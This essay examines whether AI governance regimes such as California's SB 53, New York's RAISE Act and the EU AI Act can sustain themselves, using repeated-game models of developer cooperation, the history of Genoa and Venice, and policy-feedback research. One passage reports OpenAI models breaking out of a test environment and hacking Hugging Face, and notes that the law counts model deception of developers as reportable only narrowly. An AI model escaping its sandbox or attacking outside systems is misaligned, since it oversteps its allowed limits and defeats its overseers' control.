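# Whether AI governance regimes can be designed to sustain themselves

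## The regimes in question and how they stand

An AI governance regime is a set of rules for artificial intelligence, together with the bodies that apply them and the shared expectation that people will follow them. Governments began building regimes for the most powerful AI models in 2023, so there is little evidence yet on whether they can last. In September 2025, for example, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which places safety duties on companies whose models took more than a certain amount of computation to train. No model on the market had reached that threshold when the Biden administration first wrote it into a federal order in 2023. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

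SB 53, a law meant for a handful of systems, would then apply to an industry many times larger, with more money at stake and more people paid to argue about it. Politicians will also have repeated chances to change it. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state agency must advise the Legislature on whether to redefine who the law covers, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws. Whether SB 53 is still in force in 2030 will depend partly on things its drafters could not control, such as elections and accidents. It may also depend on how the law affects the costs and loyalties of the people around it in the meantime, which a designer can try to influence.

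The rules in SB 53 mostly require disclosure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Any developer under the law must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to a law firm's summary, Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The expectation of obedience also matters, though it is harder to identify. A company that thinks Congress will void the law next year has less reason to hire a compliance team than one that thinks the law is permanent.

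### Training compute and the FLOP

To train a model such as those behind ChatGPT, a developer runs data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, which is enormous. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, instead measures how fast a chip performs these operations.

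A common rule of thumb gives the total C as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction for a token, and four more to work out the adjustment. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the line of 10²⁵ in European law and below California's line of 10²⁶. To get a feel for the larger number, take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Alone it would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶. Ten thousand such chips running flat out would need a little under four months.

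### Three instruments

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Firms above the threshold bear the costs of complying, and in SB 53 the heaviest costs fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies benefit from being exempt, which was one of the Legislature's stated aims, and regulators have a short list of firms to watch. But the threshold can also cover developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, which Maldonado calls a "compliance tax", or miss a dangerous model and leave the public to bear the risk. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also reports a worry about a "regulatory cliff", where firms stop training a model just short of the threshold or arrange their business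 to stay under the revenue figure.

Licensing is a requirement to get an authority's approval before training, releasing or selling something. The existing example in AI is for hardware. Since October 2022, American exporters have needed a license from the Commerce Department to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The chipmaker faces delays and loses sales, and the Chinese buyer goes without the chips. American AI developers who compete with that buyer stand to gain, as does US national security if the policy works as intended. For AI models, the closest thing under discussion in Washington is a power to block a release. This is similar to licensing, except that a model could be released if the authority did nothing, whereas a product that needs a license stays off the market until the authority approves it.

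AI developers themselves created the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required stronger safeguards when a model showed signs of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons. The developer pays for the tests and accepts any delay they cause, but it writes its own rule, and the public gets some idea of what it is checking. SB 53 made the practice mandatory for large developers after the Legislature found that the major ones had already made it an industry best practice but that not all of them reported consistently. Companies that already had frameworks probably lost little, and their less careful rivals now had to bear the same expense.

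Lawmakers can combine these instruments. SB 53 uses a compute threshold, along with the revenue figure, to determine which companies must have a safety framework. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging around publishing and implementing such frameworks. The paper names bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts alongside California's.

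### Where each regime stands

| Regime | Legal form | Date | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | Presidential order | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | State bill | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | State statute | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
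| EU AI Act | EU regulation | In force August 2024 | Model rules enforceable since August 2026; high-risk rules postponed |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code | July 2025 | In use |
| Company safety frameworks | Company policy | From 2023 | Required of large developers in California |
| Chip export licenses | Federal regulation | October 2022 | In force, terms revised repeatedly |
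| House AI bill | Draft | June 2026 | Not enacted |
| Senate AI bill | Draft under negotiation | September 2026 | Talks stalled; not enacted |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, and the bill that returned in 2025 lacked several of the contested provisions. One would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics had called technically infeasible, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The final text also removed the attorney general's rulemaking power and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations. The state built on the law in its first year. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes further statutes from September 2026 that include standards for outside audits of AI technology.

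New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed it again on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state is still setting up the system to administer the law. Its new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, and by then registration was open for large developers, who have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar statute. Together, the three states' laws may have effects well beyond their borders, because a company is unlikely to keep separate safety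 practices for each state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center asks whether the result is a de facto national standard.

The EU's AI Act has been law since August 2024, but its parts apply at different times. Duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks, began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that would inspect models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 where the AI is part of an already regulated product, according to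 Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The code of practice in the table helps model providers show that they meet their duties. A separate, newer code covers transparency duties such as labeling AI-generated content, and more than 180 organizations have signed it.

Two drafts in Washington matter most here, and both would preempt state law, meaning that federal law would override it. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed to preempt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in June in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI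 bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays those terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

### Compliance, survival and effectiveness

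People who ask whether an AI rule "works" may be asking about compliance, survival or effectiveness, and a rule can do well on one and badly on another. Compliance is whether those under the rule do what it requires. Survival is whether the rule stays in legal force with its duties intact. Effectiveness is whether it reduces the harm its makers worried about, compared with what would have happened without it.

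Rules can also survive without much compliance inside government. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal requirements on AI, though agencies may have done more than they recorded. European governments have also been slow. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance.

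It also helps to look at survival duty by duty, since a government can keep an instrument but drop some of the duties in it. Gaikwad and colleagues trace one such case. In December 2020 the US government told its agencies to keep inventories of the ways they used AI, a requirement that has since outlasted two changes of president. A 2024 memorandum added duties to tell people when AI was involved, to let them opt out, and to give them human review and a right of appeal. Its replacement, in April 2025, kept the inventories, the appeals and human oversight but removed the notice and opt-out duties, which had lasted about a year.

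The gap between compliance and effectiveness became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. For example, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test for deception and materially raises catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. If the state is right, OpenAI could comply fully with the reporting rule without telling the state about the hack.

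That result is especially awkward for SB 53 because *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to improve later policy, and incident reports are a large part of that evidence. The same report lists fuller incident reporting among the work California still has to do. One missed incident doesn't make the law useless. Published frameworks may restrain developers in ways that wouldn't show up in an incident log, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But nobody has yet measured how much harm SB 53 has prevented, and doing so would be hard.

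Some rules end before anyone can judge their effects. President Trump revoked the 2023 federal order in January 2025, a month before the release of Grok 3, the first model to pass the order's compute threshold. SB 1047 never took effect because Governor Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed it, and perhaps it would have caught the Hugging Face hack. It might also have provoked enough opposition to be repealed. The milder bill became law, and a legislator who cared only about a law's survival could often improve its chances by asking even less of developers. A rule's survival is therefore weak evidence that it does any good.

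## Self-enforcing and self-reinforcing institutions

A law such as SB 53 can affect its own survival only by changing something that its survival depends on. Economists and political scientists have a precise version of this idea. Game theorists usually explain a lasting institution as an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which each party does best by following the rule, given what it expects the others to do. Such an institution is called self-enforcing. For example, no American driver gains by moving to the left side of the road alone, so nearly everyone would stay on the right even without the police.

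On this account, if nobody has a reason to depart from the rule, nothing inside the institution can end it, so every collapse has to come from outside, such as from a war or a new technology. Yet some institutions seem to have caused their own collapse. The political scientists Peter Hall and Rosemary Taylor raised an objection of this kind in 1996, and Greif and Laitin (2004) concede in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* that it is basically fair. They reply that behavior can be in everyone's interest today and still slowly change the conditions that make it so.

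They define an institution as a system of rules, beliefs, norms and organizations that produces regular behavior and that no individual can change alone. An AI governance regime fits that definition.

### Quasi-parameters

In a game-theoretic model, a parameter is a condition the modeler takes as fixed, such as the number of players or how much they care about the future. A variable is something the model explains, usually what the players do. Greif and Laitin add the quasi-parameter, a condition that players take as fixed in the short run but that the institution itself slowly changes.

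A safety rule among AI developers might increase the supply of trained auditors over a decade, even though no company considers that effect when deciding whether to follow the rule this year. If the rule creates steady work for auditors, more people will train as auditors, and checking a model will get cheaper. The analyst has to establish from evidence, case by case, which conditions change in this way.

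An institution is self-reinforcing if its effects on quasi-parameters widen the range of circumstances in which people would still follow it, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. Either process can occur without changing current behavior. Everyone may comply with a rule they would abandon after a small change in circumstances, so the California Legislature could not infer from a perfect compliance record whether SB 53 was reinforcing itself.

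### Why behavior persists while conditions shift

Greif and Laitin give three reasons why people keep following a rule after conditions have changed slightly: knowledge, attention and coordination.

People seldom know one another's payoffs, patience or outside options. An established rule gives them a workable prediction of what others will do, and past conduct is the best evidence they have. Greif and Laitin draw here on Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's result that players who know only their own payoffs and patience can still learn to predict each other and settle into an equilibrium, provided their starting beliefs don't rule out what actually happens. A publicly known rule can supply those beliefs. Afterward, as long as everyone else acts as before, nobody has much reason to suspect that the underlying conditions have changed.

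Attention is scarce, and following a rule saves thought. A company with a routine for testing its models probably doesn't ask before every release whether the routine still serves its interests. People who do notice that this has changed may prefer to keep quiet about it.

Even when all the parties notice, they still have to coordinate. Several new patterns of behavior may be possible, and the parties may disagree about which is best or wait for someone else to organize the switch. Until they share an expectation about what comes next, each is safest doing what it did before.

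For these reasons Greif and Laitin expect long periods of apparent calm followed by abrupt change, typically when a crisis reveals that the old behavior had already stopped being an equilibrium. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. The leading developers are few, watch one another closely, and can pay people to think about strategy, so a rule is probably less likely to survive through inattention among them than among millions of drivers. But they would find it as hard as anyone to coordinate on something new.

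### Two developers and a safety rule

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Two AI developers decide in every period whether to keep a safety rule, such as finishing a set of tests before releasing a model. One developer's payoff in a single period depends on what both do:

| | The other keeps the rule | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the rule** | 3 | 0 |
| **Breaks the rule** | 5 | 1 |

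Each developer gets 3 if both comply (R), 5 if it alone breaks the rule (T), and 1 if both break it (P). If they faced this choice only once, each would do better by breaking the rule whatever the other did, so both would get 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each developer keeps the rule for as long as the other has kept it, and abandons it for good after the first breach. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the future, so that a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ now. A developer that keeps the rule forever gets

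R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If it breaks the rule now, it gets T once and P in every later period:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the rule is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers above, δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Meeting this condition makes compliance possible but not certain. If each developer expects the other to break the rule, both will break it, however patient they are.

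If δ stays at 0.6 while the temptation T grows, perhaps because the market for new models gets larger, the same condition puts a ceiling on T of (R − δP)/(1 − δ), which is 2.4/0.4, or 6. The developers therefore comply fully as T rises from 5 to 6, and an observer recording their behavior would have no warning that the rule collapses at 7, where they would need a δ of about 0.67.

Suppose instead that the rule itself changes one of the payoffs. Years of joint compliance might earn the industry some public trust and raise R to 3.5. The ceiling on T would then be (3.5 − 0.6)/0.4, or 7.25, so compliance would hold even if T were 7. R is now a quasi-parameter, and the rule is self-reinforcing. A modest rise in R has a large effect because a developer that complies collects R in every period, whereas one that cheats collects T only once. If P, the payoff after a breakdown, rose, each increase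 of 0.1 would lower the ceiling by 0.15.

Real developers also differ, and a rule that depends on mutual compliance lasts only if the party most inclined to leave keeps complying. If one developer has a δ of 0.6 and its rival a δ of 0.45, the rival breaks the rule at a temptation of 5, even though the first developer would have kept to it.

The example also leaves out the state. A fine like those in SB 53 lowers T only if companies expect someone to collect it. The attorney general and the Legislature are then players too, with their own reasons to act or not. Greif and Laitin point out that even the original prisoner's dilemma story depends on a legal system that carries out its threats. Medieval Genoa had to create an enforcer whose threats people would believe.

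### Genoa and Venice

Greif and Laitin's main evidence is a comparison of Venice and Genoa, two Italian trading republics. In both cities, powerful clans agreed to cooperate so that all could profit from overseas trade, and an oligarchy chose leaders who had to obey the law. Venice kept political order through large economic changes, while Genoa's order often broke down.

The Genoese organized themselves as a commune around 1096, under elected consuls who represented the main clans. Deterrence kept the peace: each of the two strongest clans expected the other to seize the city if it could, and neither tried because the other was strong enough to resist. But their cooperation made Genoa richer and therefore more tempting to seize. The clans bought and fortified land, built up networks of clients, and raised their members to value loyalty and revenge.

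In 1154 the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, began trying to regain control of northern Italy. The threat gave Genoa's clans less reason to attack each other, and the city acquired possessions overseas and expanded its trade. In 1164 civil wars in Germany distracted the emperor, and the threat fell back to roughly its level before 1154. Genoa had been peaceful then, but this time it fell into a long civil war. Greif and Laitin infer that Genoa had changed internally. Its wealth and the clans' military strength had grown, and the clans could no longer deter each other without an outside threat.

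The fighting was worst between 1189 and 1194, when it threatened the city's existence. By then the emperor needed Genoa's navy, and he used promises and threats to get the clans to accept a new arrangement. The city would hire an outsider, called a podestà, for a year at a time to serve as military leader, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers, and if one clan attacked, he could side with the other. This threat was credible because he received his high wage only at the end of a successful term, and a clan that had taken over the city would have had no reason to pay him. The delayed wage also discouraged him from crushing a whole clan when a few of its members broke the law, since that would have upset the balance that his pay depended on. A committee drawn from the city's neighborhoods, too large for any clan to dominate, selected his successor.

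Peace and growth returned for a time, but each clan kept arming and recruiting to be ready for the next fight. Families bound themselves by contract into larger alliances called alberghi, usually under the surname of the strongest clan, and by the fifteenth century about 30 of these dominated the city. Trade and clan patronage also gave the commoners enough money and organization to form their own faction. Eventually no podestà could keep the factions in balance, and the system collapsed after roughly 140 years.

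Venice began in much the same way, with clans fighting for centuries over the office of Doge, the city's ruler. In the eleventh century the decline of Byzantine naval power increased what a united Venice could earn, and the clans built a different institution, based on the belief that all of them would join forces against any clan that tried to take power. Advisory councils began to limit the Doge in 1032, and a rule of 1172 forbade him to act against his councilors' advice. To choose a new Doge, the Venetians drew a committee of 30 by lot from the Great Council, then went through nine more steps of lots and delegation before a candidate reached the assembly. No family could have two members on a committee. Many people held office, each for a short term, and the city divided the profits of cooperation among all the important clans.

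A Venetian clan gained little by fortifying its houses or recruiting clients, because its share didn't depend on its strength. As the clans became less important, a coup became less likely to succeed, and the republic could withstand larger shocks. In Genoa a clan's prospects did depend on its strength, so every clan prepared for war even during the peaceful years. An AI regime that gave developers a say over the rules in proportion to their size might have a similar flaw, since each developer would have a reason to spend on influence even while it complied.

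*International trade and institutional change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) gives a less favorable account of Venice. It describes political openness and social mobility until about 1300, followed by three centuries of oligarchy and monopoly. Puga and Trefler think trade drove both phases by changing who had money and hence power. A broad group of newly rich merchants first pushed for limits on the Doge, but from 1297, they find, a small and especially wealthy group blocked political and economic competition. Greif and Laitin, by contrast, stress that Venice several times admitted rising families to its ruling group. If Puga and Trefler are right, the republic lasted partly because insiders excluded later entrants, and it came to serve fewer people than it had under the institutions the merchants built.

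It is also unclear how much two cities can prove. Greif and Laitin already knew what had happened in both cities when they decided which conditions to treat as quasi-parameters. Aydinonat and Ylikoski (2021), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, call the concept ingenious but describe quasi-parameters as placeholders for whatever turns out to have mattered. In their view, the historical detail provides the explanation, and a reader could discard the formal models without losing much. The economic historian Gregory Clark is harsher. As Hedoin (2017) summarizes his criticism, this style of research relies on factors that nobody can observe or quantify and fails to produce testable results. In the review of Greif's work that Pollock quotes in *Is Game Theory of Any Value for the Historical Analysis of Institutions?*, the complaint is that the same observable facts can accompany radically different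 outcomes, depending on beliefs and norms.

Greif and Laitin accept part of this. They admit that their models will keep a "tautological residue" until someone tests them on new evidence, and they propose a test of whether marriage between clans became more common over time in Venice than in Genoa, as their account implies it should have. Their second comparison is of ethnic politics in Nigeria and Estonia. After its civil war, Nigeria had 12 states, each funded largely by oil revenue. This gave smaller ethnic groups a reason to stress their distinctness and demand their own states, and by 1996 there were 36. In Estonia, young Russian speakers had good reasons to learn Estonian and assimilate, so Greif and Laitin predicted that the country's main political division would slowly fade. Because this prediction could turn out to be wrong, it tests their theory better than an explanation of a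 known outcome does. So far, the case studies make self-undermining institutions believable but don't show how common they are.

### The effect of a known end date

Greif and Laitin write in a footnote that if people know when an institution will collapse, it has to be modeled as a finite game, and far fewer kinds of behavior can be self-enforcing. This point may matter more for AI than it did for Genoa.

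If the two developers know that period 10 will be their last, both will break the rule in that period because there is no future cooperation to lose. Both can foresee this in period 9, and since nothing they do then will change what happens in period 10, they break the rule in period 9 too. The same reasoning applies to period 8 and every earlier period. A rule that was stable with a δ of 0.6 and no known end now fails in the first period, and would do so even if the known end were a thousand periods away.

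Suppose instead that the developers don't know which period will be the last, and let h be the chance that any given period is. The effective weight on the future becomes δ(1 − h). With T at 5, the rule survives if 0.6 × (1 − h) is at least 0.5, so h can be as high as one in six. The developers can therefore keep the rule when they expect only six periods on average, though they couldn't keep it for ten periods with a known end.

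AI developers might expect a decisive final stage, in which whoever first builds a sufficiently capable system gains a lead that nobody can close. The winner would then lose nothing if a rival refused to cooperate, so the threat that enforces the rule would disappear. A vague expectation of this kind need not do much damage. But as the stage comes closer and its date becomes clearer, h rises, and cooperation becomes hardest to sustain just when the models are most powerful. This can happen even if the developers are wrong about the final stage, as long as they believe in it or each suspects that the other does.

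The argument assumes that breaking the rule is profitable in the last period, which it may not be. A developer who thought an untested final system might well kill its own staff and customers could prefer to finish the tests whatever its rival did. The rule would then hold in the last period without any threat, and the unraveling would never start. The argument therefore depends heavily on how dangerous developers think the last step is to themselves. It also makes the strong assumption that developers reason many moves ahead and trust each other to do the same.

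A penalty that takes effect before the end would also help. In the example, an expected fine of a little more than 2 would make following the rule the better choice even in period 10. If developers come to expect a final stage, governments would do better to rely on inspections and the power to block a release than on developers' interest in one another's future goodwill.

### Whether slow undermining must end in failure

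Greif and Laitin also claim that an institution will eventually fail unless it reinforces itself at least weakly, by which they mean that the range of situations in which people would follow it doesn't shrink.

In Greif and Laitin's formal model, each period of cooperation changes the payoff from cooperating by a fixed amount. For the two developers, R might start at 3 and fall by 0.1 a period, while the extra gain from cheating stays at 2. With δ at 0.6, the rule holds only while R is at least 2.33. If the developers don't notice the trend, they keep the rule for seven periods and break it in the eighth. If they do notice, they know that cooperation has a final period, so by the reasoning about end dates it never begins. Greif and Laitin add that people who foresee trouble often have other options, such as redesigning the institution, as the Genoese did when they brought in the podestà.

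Greif and Laitin's conclusion depends on the steps staying the same size. If R is again fixed at 3, T starts at 5, and each period of compliance moves T halfway to 5.9, then T rises to 5.45, 5.68 and 5.79, but never passes 5.9. The rule is by definition undermining itself, since every period reduces the further temptation it could withstand. But T stays below the ceiling of 6, so the rule never breaks. It holds even if both developers can foresee the whole path, because neither would gain by cheating in any period. In general, a rule survives if all the undermining still to come adds up to less than its margin of safety, which in this case was 1 at the start. Greif and Laitin are right about undermining that continues at a steady rate, but wrong to treat self-reinforcement as a requirement for every lasting institution.

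A weaker version of their claim holds up better, namely that the rule becomes more vulnerable to surprises over time. With T close to 5.9, a surprise that adds 0.2 is enough to end the rule, whereas at the start it would have taken an increase of more than 1. That difference could be decisive in AI, where surprises are common. Reinforcement doesn't guarantee that a rule survives, since the stronger rule, with a ceiling of 7.25, would still fail if T jumped to 8.

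It makes sense for someone designing a regime to compare how quickly a rule undermines itself with how long it has to work. The podestà system contained the causes of its own failure and still lasted well over a century. A safety rule meant to last only ten years, until regulators have something better, could undermine itself the whole time and still work for as long as it is needed.

### Rising benefits and later models

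The political scientist Paul Pierson gave a simpler account of persistence in 2000, building on work about why welfare programs are hard to cut. As people adapt to an arrangement, switching to another becomes harder, so the arrangement becomes more stable. Greif and Laitin think this is too vague about which conditions are changing. They also object that Pierson treats the forces that strengthen an institution as internal to politics and those that weaken it as external, when the same institution can produce both.

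Their deeper disagreement is about whether rising benefits are enough. Greif and Laitin argue that a program's benefits can rise without increasing its support, and that its support can grow even as its benefits fall. In their example, social security, a successful pension system helps people live longer and may lead them to have fewer children, since they no longer need children to support them in old age. With more retirees for each worker, the system becomes a worse deal, but its political support grows because there are more elderly voters to defend it.

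In the two-developer example, if R rises from 3 to 3.5 while T climbs from 5 to 8, the rule collapses even though compliance brings a larger payoff than before. If R instead slips to 2.8 while P drops from 1 to 0, compliance brings a smaller payoff, but the highest T the rule can withstand rises from 6 to 7 because a breakdown would be much worse. Genoa's history looks like the first case, since cooperation made the clans rich and gave them more to fight over. Pierson's view was less crude than this contrast may suggest, and Greif and Laitin acknowledge that he allowed for slow damage accumulating beneath short-term stability. Their narrower point still seems right, and it means that growing benefits from an AI rule would not by themselves show that the rule was becoming safer from repeal.

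Greif and Laitin used the theory of repeated games, in which the same game recurs, even though they wanted to explain how an institution changes the game. They defended this choice as closer to how people think, but called for more explicitly dynamic models. Bisin and Verdier (2020) discuss such models, in which institutions and culture both change over time, and work through one about the protection of property rights and a culture of conflict. A model of this kind is better suited to cases like the Genoese norm of revenge, which the clans taught their children and which made the next war more likely.

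Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2021) argue in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* that most institutions constantly change, but that past choices shape how they change and how they respond to shocks. They call this "path-dependent change". The US government's inventories of its own AI use, which outlasted the notice and opt-out duties, fit this pattern fairly well. On this view, the early choices in SB 53 could influence California's AI rules long after the Legislature had rewritten most of the text.

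A rule can also change while its text stays the same. Aydinonat and Ylikoski recommend the work of Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier, who treat formal rules as incomplete contracts. In their account of the European Union, member states write the treaties, and then the Parliament, the Council and the Commission bargain over what the ambiguous passages mean. The resulting habits influence the next treaty. Something similar may be happening with SB 53. When California concluded that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold, every other developer learned something about what it could leave unreported.

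This kind of bargaining tends to favor the party with more resources, which can hold out for the version of the rule it prefers. Aydinonat and Ylikoski take that point from the political scientist Jack Knight, who argued that people design institutions mainly to gain an advantage over others. The two developers in the example were equals and cared about the rule only for its effect on their payoffs. In practice, the companies and officials subject to an AI rule will also try to rewrite it, and the rule can change how much money and organization each side brings to the attempt.

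## How a policy changes its own supporters and opponents

Policy feedback is political scientists' term for the effect a policy has on later politics, and therefore on its own survival. SB 53 would produce feedback if, for example, it led a few hundred people to build careers auditing AI models and they then lobbied against its repeal. Favorable polls alone wouldn't show feedback, because the law didn't change the minds of voters who wanted AI safety rules before 2025 and still do.

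A popular policy may also lack a constituency, meaning a group that gains from a rule, knows it, and is organized enough to defend it. In 2009 the Obama administration gave the middle class a large payroll tax cut in an almost invisible form. Few Americans knew about it by the 2010 election, according to EconoFact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021), so they could hardly defend it. Most voters also rarely think about the tax deduction for charitable gifts, which has existed since 1917, but charities have become powerful defenders of it, as Galvin and Thurston point out in *The Limits of Policy Feedback as a Party-Building Tool*. They similarly think the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, owed its resilience more to hospitals and insurers than to grateful voters.

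### Why Reagan and Thatcher cut so little

Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both wanted a smaller welfare state and won large election victories, yet the main social programs outlasted them. Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, argues that earlier theories failed to predict this because they treated cutting a program as the reverse of creating one.

Suppose a government takes $1,000 a year from each of a million pensioners so that 100 million taxpayers can save $10 each. The pensioners will notice and may well remember it at the next election, while most of the taxpayers won't. Pierson also cites evidence from psychology that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which gives the pensioners a further advantage. Politicians who want cuts therefore put much of their effort into avoiding blame. They make the cuts hard to see, share responsibility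 with the other party, or compensate the groups that could hurt them most.

The programs had helped to create these obstacles by giving people income and a reason to organize. Pierson cites an estimate that in many countries almost half of the electorate drew income from the welfare state, as recipients or employees. By the late 1980s AARP, the American lobby for older people, had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300. It had attracted members by selling them insurance to supplement Medicare, the federal health program for the elderly, so Medicare had created the market that funded a lobby to defend it.

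A further obstacle was that people who have paid into a pension scheme for decades plan their retirement around it and feel they have earned it. In a scheme like Social Security, today's workers pay for today's retirees, so switching to private accounts would require one generation to pay for its parents' pensions while saving for its own. This double cost grows as the scheme matures.

Programs also build state capacity, the staff and expertise a government needs to run them. In the 1940s, Social Security had few beneficiaries to defend it, and the officials who ran it did much of the defending.

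The record under Reagan and Thatcher fits this account fairly well. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts in Social Security for people who retired early, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against penalizing them unfairly. Thatcher had more success with Britain's earnings-related state pension, which had begun only in 1978. Her government proposed to abolish it, met resistance, and in 1986 settled for a large cut in its future benefits. Far fewer people depended on this eight-year-old scheme than on Social Security, which had been running for more than forty years.

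A critic writing for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Pierson was explaining something that never happened, since neither leader made a frontal attack on the welfare state and Reagan's most radical proposals had no support in Congress. Pierson could reply that leaders hold back because they expect to lose, so their caution is itself a result of feedback. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both a failed attack and the absence of one would then support it. The British pension is better evidence, because the government did attack it, and got further against a young program.

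### How a policy loses support

Most early research on policy feedback was about programs that grew stronger over time, such as Social Security. In *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argued that policies probably also weaken their own support very often. Their later article, *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2014), describes three ways this can happen in a democracy.

A policy may impose losses that an organized group didn't anticipate. This is most likely when the law is complicated, or when its benefits come early and its losses come late, so that a group strong enough to block it accepts it instead. Utilities and fossil-fuel companies did little to stop clean-energy laws in several American states, then fought back once they understood what the laws would do to their existing plants. An AI developer that accepted SB 53 because it expected compliance to cost little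 might do the same if plaintiffs began using its published safety framework against it in court.

Losses can also weaken support for a policy when politicians draw voters' attention to them. Voters dislike losses more than they like gains, so a party that opposes the policy can benefit by finding people the policy has hurt and publicizing their cases. This works only if the losses are visible and easy to trace to the policy, and if the party has something to gain from the fight. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of how Americans' views of the Affordable Care Act changed, Jacobs and Mettler stress that a policy's burdens, as well as its benefits, produce feedback. The law's sponsors seem to have understood this, since they scheduled some popular provisions to start almost at once and the penalty for going without insurance to start later.

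The third mechanism is the growth of alternatives over time. A new policy may have no serious rival. As its defects become clear, officials and experts look for something better, and other governments try out different versions. Whether officials then abandon the policy depends on how serious the defects are and how much it costs to switch. Pension systems are very expensive to replace, but a reporting rule for AI developers is not. SB 53 may even speed up its own replacement, since part of its purpose is to gather evidence for better laws, and a legislature that used the evidence to replace it with a better law would be fulfilling that purpose.

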